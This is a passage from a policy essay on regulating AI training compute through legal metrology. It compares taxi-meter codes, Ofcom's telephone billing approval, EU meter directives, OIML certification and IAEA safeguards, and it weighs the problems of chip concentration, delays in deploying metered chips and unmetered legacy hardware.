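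The code is still tentative in the 2026 edition of the US handbook, NIST's *Transportation Network Measurement Systems* (2026), and is "not intended to be enforced". It allows a 2.5% error in distance, so a 10-mile trip may be off by a quarter of a mile. For time, the limit is 5 seconds or 0.5%, whichever is greater. NIST describes these limits as proposals that the working group must confirm with performance data.

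An inspector tests the system by driving a measured course of at least a mile, using a representative sample of phones instead of every driver's. The company must protect the data and the fare calculation against unauthorised changes, and log every change to its code that affects the measurement. It does not have to keep the log for more than a year. If an official asks about a change, the company has two business days to explain it.

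This approach treats the company's software and servers as the instrument and the phones as replaceable parts. It would be the easiest model to apply to existing chip counters, because an authority could examine a developer's accounting software and test a sample of chips. But the company writes the software and keeps the log, so an official learns of a change only if the company records it honestly. A passenger can at least compare the receipt with a map of the route, but nobody outside an AI developer sees anything comparable.

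The code also applies only to fares based on actual time or distance. In 2016, Uber began quoting fixed fares before the ride. The code doesn't cover a company that does this, because the measurement no longer determines the price. A cloud company could avoid a rule on per-operation billing by charging by the hour. A statutory limit on training compute would be harder to avoid this way, since the quantity to be measured would be set by law rather than by the seller.

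US procedure partly explains why codes take so long. According to ISWM, proposals to amend the handbook are due by mid-August. Regional associations consider them in the autumn, a national committee in January and the full membership in July. The states must then write the result into their own law. A proposal can pass in under a year, but many do not. In 2024 the council added a tentative code for electricity meters outside the utilities, under an item number that dates from 2016. The charging-station code is no longer tentative.

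### Telephone and data bills

Telephone companies measure their customers' use with network equipment and software that also serve other purposes. A caller cannot easily check the recorded length of a call, let alone how much data a phone has used. Ofcom (2014), the UK communications regulator, therefore requires large providers to have their entire metering and billing system approved, from the network equipment to the bill.

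| Quantity | Permitted error |
|---|---|
| Length of a call | 1 second or 0.01% |
| Volume of data | 100 kB or 0.01% |
| Number of chargeable events | 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000 |
| Time of day | 1 second |
| Charge for one event | 0.1p or 0.01% |

Where the table gives two limits, the looser one applies. For data, the percentage limit applies above 1 GB, so a 10 GB download may be off by up to 1 MB. A reading outside these limits counts as an error, and the approval body judges the system by how many errors it makes over 12 months.

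These limits are far stricter than those for electricity. A class C household meter may be off by 0.7% at normal load and room temperature, 70 times the percentage allowed for data. A network counts bytes that are already digital, whereas an electricity meter has to sense a current. If a law applied the 0.004% limit to a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the permitted error would be 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would perform in less than two minutes. Ofcom's limits suggest that such accuracy is reasonable for a digital count, once everyone agrees on what to count.

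Ofcom relies more on control of the provider's processes than on seals. The provider describes its system and the risks to accuracy, then writes a plan for measuring its own performance. An independent approval body reviews both documents and audits how the system runs. The provider must analyse the risks of every planned change but does not need a new certificate for each one. It reports its performance monthly, must notify the approval body of a serious failure within five working days, and may not profit from that failure. If it cannot identify the customers it overcharged, it can give the money to charity.

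A provider has six months to apply after it comes under the rules, another six to agree a plan, and up to 24 more to comply, for a total of up to three years. A first approval requires at least six months of performance data, and the certificate lasts at most three years. Ofcom's *Metering and billing* (2023) gives £55 million as the turnover at which approval becomes compulsory and lists three approval bodies, all accredited by the national accreditation service.

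The scheme grew slowly. Ofcom's predecessor issued a direction in July 2003, and Ofcom reported that 17 of the 32 participating companies had approval almost three years later. Approval for internet billing was voluntary at first and became compulsory under changes that took effect in October 2018.

A similar scheme for AI developers could start before any chip had a sealed meter. An approval body could examine how a developer counts its training compute, run reference workloads on some of its chips and audit the records. Illinois's planned third-party audits might be a place to try this.

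The scheme would be weaker for compute than for telephone bills because the incentives differ. A telephone company loses money if it fails to record a call, and its customers complain if it bills them for one they didn't make. Ofcom therefore leaves the controls on undercharging voluntary for companies that bill the public. A developer near a threshold benefits from every operation it fails to count, and has no customers who would notice. Auditors would have to look for undercounting themselves, for example by checking the developer's count against its electricity use and chip purchase records.

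### Who could run a scheme for compute

Notified bodies already know how to examine instruments, issue certificates and audit factories. In *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology*, Thiel (2025), of Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, suggests that supervision under the AI Act could build on such bodies and on existing market surveillance. According to the paper, the MID and the separate directive for shop scales cover about 345 million instruments sold in Europe each year.

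However, the AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. The compute threshold is in the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which give notified bodies no role. A body designated under the AI Act would therefore have no authority to certify a compute meter, so the EU would have to add a category to the MID or write a new law.

Bringing compute meters under the law would also require enough certification bodies to be ready. To avoid a queue, the EU lets member states designate these bodies before the new rules in the charging amendment apply. The bodies may issue early certificates for gas, electricity and thermal energy meters, but not for charging systems.

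Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, so they may choose a lenient one. This could be a serious problem for compute meters, because a few chipmakers would provide most of the notified bodies' work. Ofcom's scheme has the same weakness, which Ofcom limits by requiring companies to get its consent before they change approval body. Regulators could adopt that rule for compute meters or assign the examiner themselves.

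National metrology institutes, such as PTB in Germany and NIST in the United States, would be the natural choice to write the reference workloads. They already compare their standards for mass, voltage and time with one another. For compute, several institutes could run the same programs on the same chips and investigate any difference in the counts. They have less experience finding hidden functions in a chip.

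Security-certification laboratories have experience evaluating smart cards under an international standard called the Common Criteria, and Germany has already applied this kind of certification to metering. A 2016 law required smart electricity meters to communicate through certified gateways, and the federal cybersecurity office certified the first gateway in December 2018. The government waited until three manufacturers had certified products before starting the compulsory rollout in early 2020. A compute scheme that required more than one certified supplier could face a similar wait.

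In a domestic scheme, a metrology institute could publish the rules for reference workloads, a security laboratory could examine the metering block, and a notified body could combine the results and issue the certificate. Each organisation would do what it does well, but someone would have to be responsible for faults outside all three roles. The household meters that misread dimmed lamps had passed every required test, and no one was responsible for checking whether the tests reflected conditions in real homes.

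### Using another country's test results

The OIML Certification System, which began in 2018, lets a manufacturer that sells a scale in ten countries reuse the results of one round of climate-chamber tests instead of paying for ten. The manufacturer applies to an issuing authority in a participating country. That authority has the scale tested against an OIML Recommendation and issues a certificate with a full test report. Authorities in other participating countries have undertaken to use the report when they decide whether to approve the scale. They may still require extra tests for national rules, and they make the final decision.

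To make the reports credible, issuing authorities and laboratories have to show their competence, normally through accreditation or an assessment by experts from other participants. They also all use the same test procedures and report format, set out in the Recommendation for that category of instrument. There is no Recommendation for compute meters, so the system could not include them until OIML member states agreed on one.

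The United States and China both belong to the OIML, so rival states already work together on measurement. They could probably share the results of accuracy tests on a compute meter, because the tests are easy to repeat. If a Chinese laboratory reported that a chip had counted a reference workload to within 0.1%, an American laboratory could buy the same model and run the same program to check the result.

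Security is harder to certify, because the reliability of a report that a laboratory found no backdoor depends on the laboratory's skill and honesty. The Certification System assesses laboratories' competence but relies on goodwill. It was not designed for cases where a laboratory's own government might want the meter to read low. Security certification has not solved this problem either. About 30 countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, but China is not among them, and the general agreement covers only the lower levels of scrutiny.

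Rival states would therefore need to examine the design, either jointly or separately. Each could send its own experts to read the circuit description, then pick chips at random from the other's data centres and open them in its own laboratory. Neither state would have to trust the other's certificate, and the OIML's procedures would still save effort on accuracy tests.

### A new international body

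*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much larger system to stop training runs above an agreed limit. The system would combine caps built into chips, licences, export controls and a global register of the compute supply. The proposal draws on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons, and does not assume that the political will, institutions or technology already exist.

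The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check countries' declarations of nuclear material using accounting records, site visits, remote surveillance and environmental samples. Ansari finds similarities between nuclear material and advanced chips: both have civilian and military uses, require large investments, can be counted, and come from few suppliers. A register of chips would correspond to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and electricity monitoring would play a role similar to environmental sampling.

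Ansari also points out where the comparison fails. Smuggled chips don't give off radiation that border detectors can pick up, as nuclear material does, and trained models, unlike uranium, can be copied. The IAEA works with the consent of states and cannot force its way into a facility, and the system around it took decades to build. Ansari expects compute governance to develop in layers, with domestic rules first, then agreements between two states and finally a multilateral treaty, much as agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union preceded wider ones.

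Starting with a domestic metering scheme would produce tested definitions, reference workloads and experienced examiners, all of which an international inspectorate would need. The treaty might still need stronger hardware.

### The Open Compute Verification Observatory

In 2026, a researcher working on tools for auditing AI chips proposed a first step that needs no treaty or new hardware. Publicly funded computing centres would publish readings from their chips, such as power, temperature and clock speed, and label them with what the chips were doing. Researchers could use this open archive to test methods of distinguishing between training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. The archive could later include measurements from network cables, external power sensors and cryptographic attestation. The long-term aim is a shared measurement body comparable to the BIPM.

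The proposal names Switzerland as a possible starting point. The Swiss supercomputer Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and a national project uses it to train Apertus, a model with public parameters and training data. A public project like this can provide both chips and labels, and it has fewer secrets to protect. Commercial developers with this many chips would probably not publish labels, and individual researchers who could supply labels lack the chips.

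The author raises several objections to the idea. Chip readings stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them, and the operator can forge them. Participation would be voluntary, so the archive would mainly cover organisations that nobody is worried about. The scheme might also do harm if a company joined to look cooperative and then argued that a compulsory one was unnecessary. The author replies that the first stage is meant to build shared methods and institutions rather than to catch cheats.

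That reply is reasonable but incomplete. An observatory could supply the recordings of real training runs that an examiner would need for realistic tests, and show whether centres with different chips obtain the same count for the same work. But the readings in the proposal are mostly for recognising activities. To prepare for a compute meter, participants should also publish operation counts and the dimensions of the multiplications, so that others can calculate the correct total. A government should not treat membership in the observatory as evidence of compliance.

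### Few factories and many unmetered chips

The strongest practical argument for type approval of compute meters is that so few companies make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, and Ansari names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only makers at the most advanced level. A handful of approvals could therefore cover most new AI chips. In ordinary legal metrology, by contrast, authorities deal with many manufacturers in 14 categories of instrument.

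The same concentration causes political trouble. Countries that import chips may object to a device whose design and keys the United States and its allies control. They would have less reason to object to a meter that only reports than to one that can switch the chip off, but a report can also reveal what a country is doing. A chipmaker with few competitors could also threaten to delay its products if it found the approval requirements too demanding.

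The other difficulty is that metered chips may arrive too late. Ansari cites development and deployment times that total five and a half to eight years. If chipmakers began in January 2027, metered chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, new factories and training spread over many sites will have weakened governments' ability to impose such hardware by about 2032. In the optimistic scenario, this happens around 2036.

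A law would probably be ready before metered chips. If the EU proposed a compute-meter category in January 2027 and kept to the charging timetable, the law would enter into force in May 2028 and apply from November 2030. But if chipmakers waited until May 2028 to start work, metered chips would become widespread only between late 2033 and mid-2036. Governments could avoid some of this delay by paying for prototypes while they negotiate. Ansari recommends funding the research first and warns against passing laws that assume the technology already exists. Germany had a mild version of this problem with fast chargers, for which approved meters were unavailable for years.

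Meanwhile, developers will keep using chips they already own, none of which has a sealed meter. Even a small share of these chips would make a total much less accurate. Suppose 8,000 chips in a cluster have meters accurate to within 2% and 2,000 older chips rely on estimates accurate to within 30%. If every chip does the same amount of work, the total could be off by 7.6%, with the older chips accounting for 6 percentage points of that.

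Legal metrology usually exempts equipment already in use from new requirements. The EU ruled out any duty to retrofit existing charging stations. In the United States, a new requirement can start as "nonretroactive", meaning it applies only to new equipment and equipment that newly enters commercial use. According to ISWM's guide, officials can later extend it to all equipment, after a period that may match the equipment's average useful life. Exempting old fuel pumps does little harm because they wear out and, until then, still have approved meters of some kind. Exempting old chips would be riskier because a developer could avoid metering by collecting them for one large training run.

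A compute law could let owners keep their old chips but count each one at its highest possible speed, as it would a chip with a broken seal. At their peak 8-bit rate, 10,000 unmetered H100s would be counted as reaching 10^25 FLOP in about six days, though they would need 29 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed. Developers could still use them to serve customers and for small models, where the overcount would not matter, but they would have a good reason to buy metered chips for a run near the threshold. As with inspections, the authority would still need a chip register to find undeclared chips.
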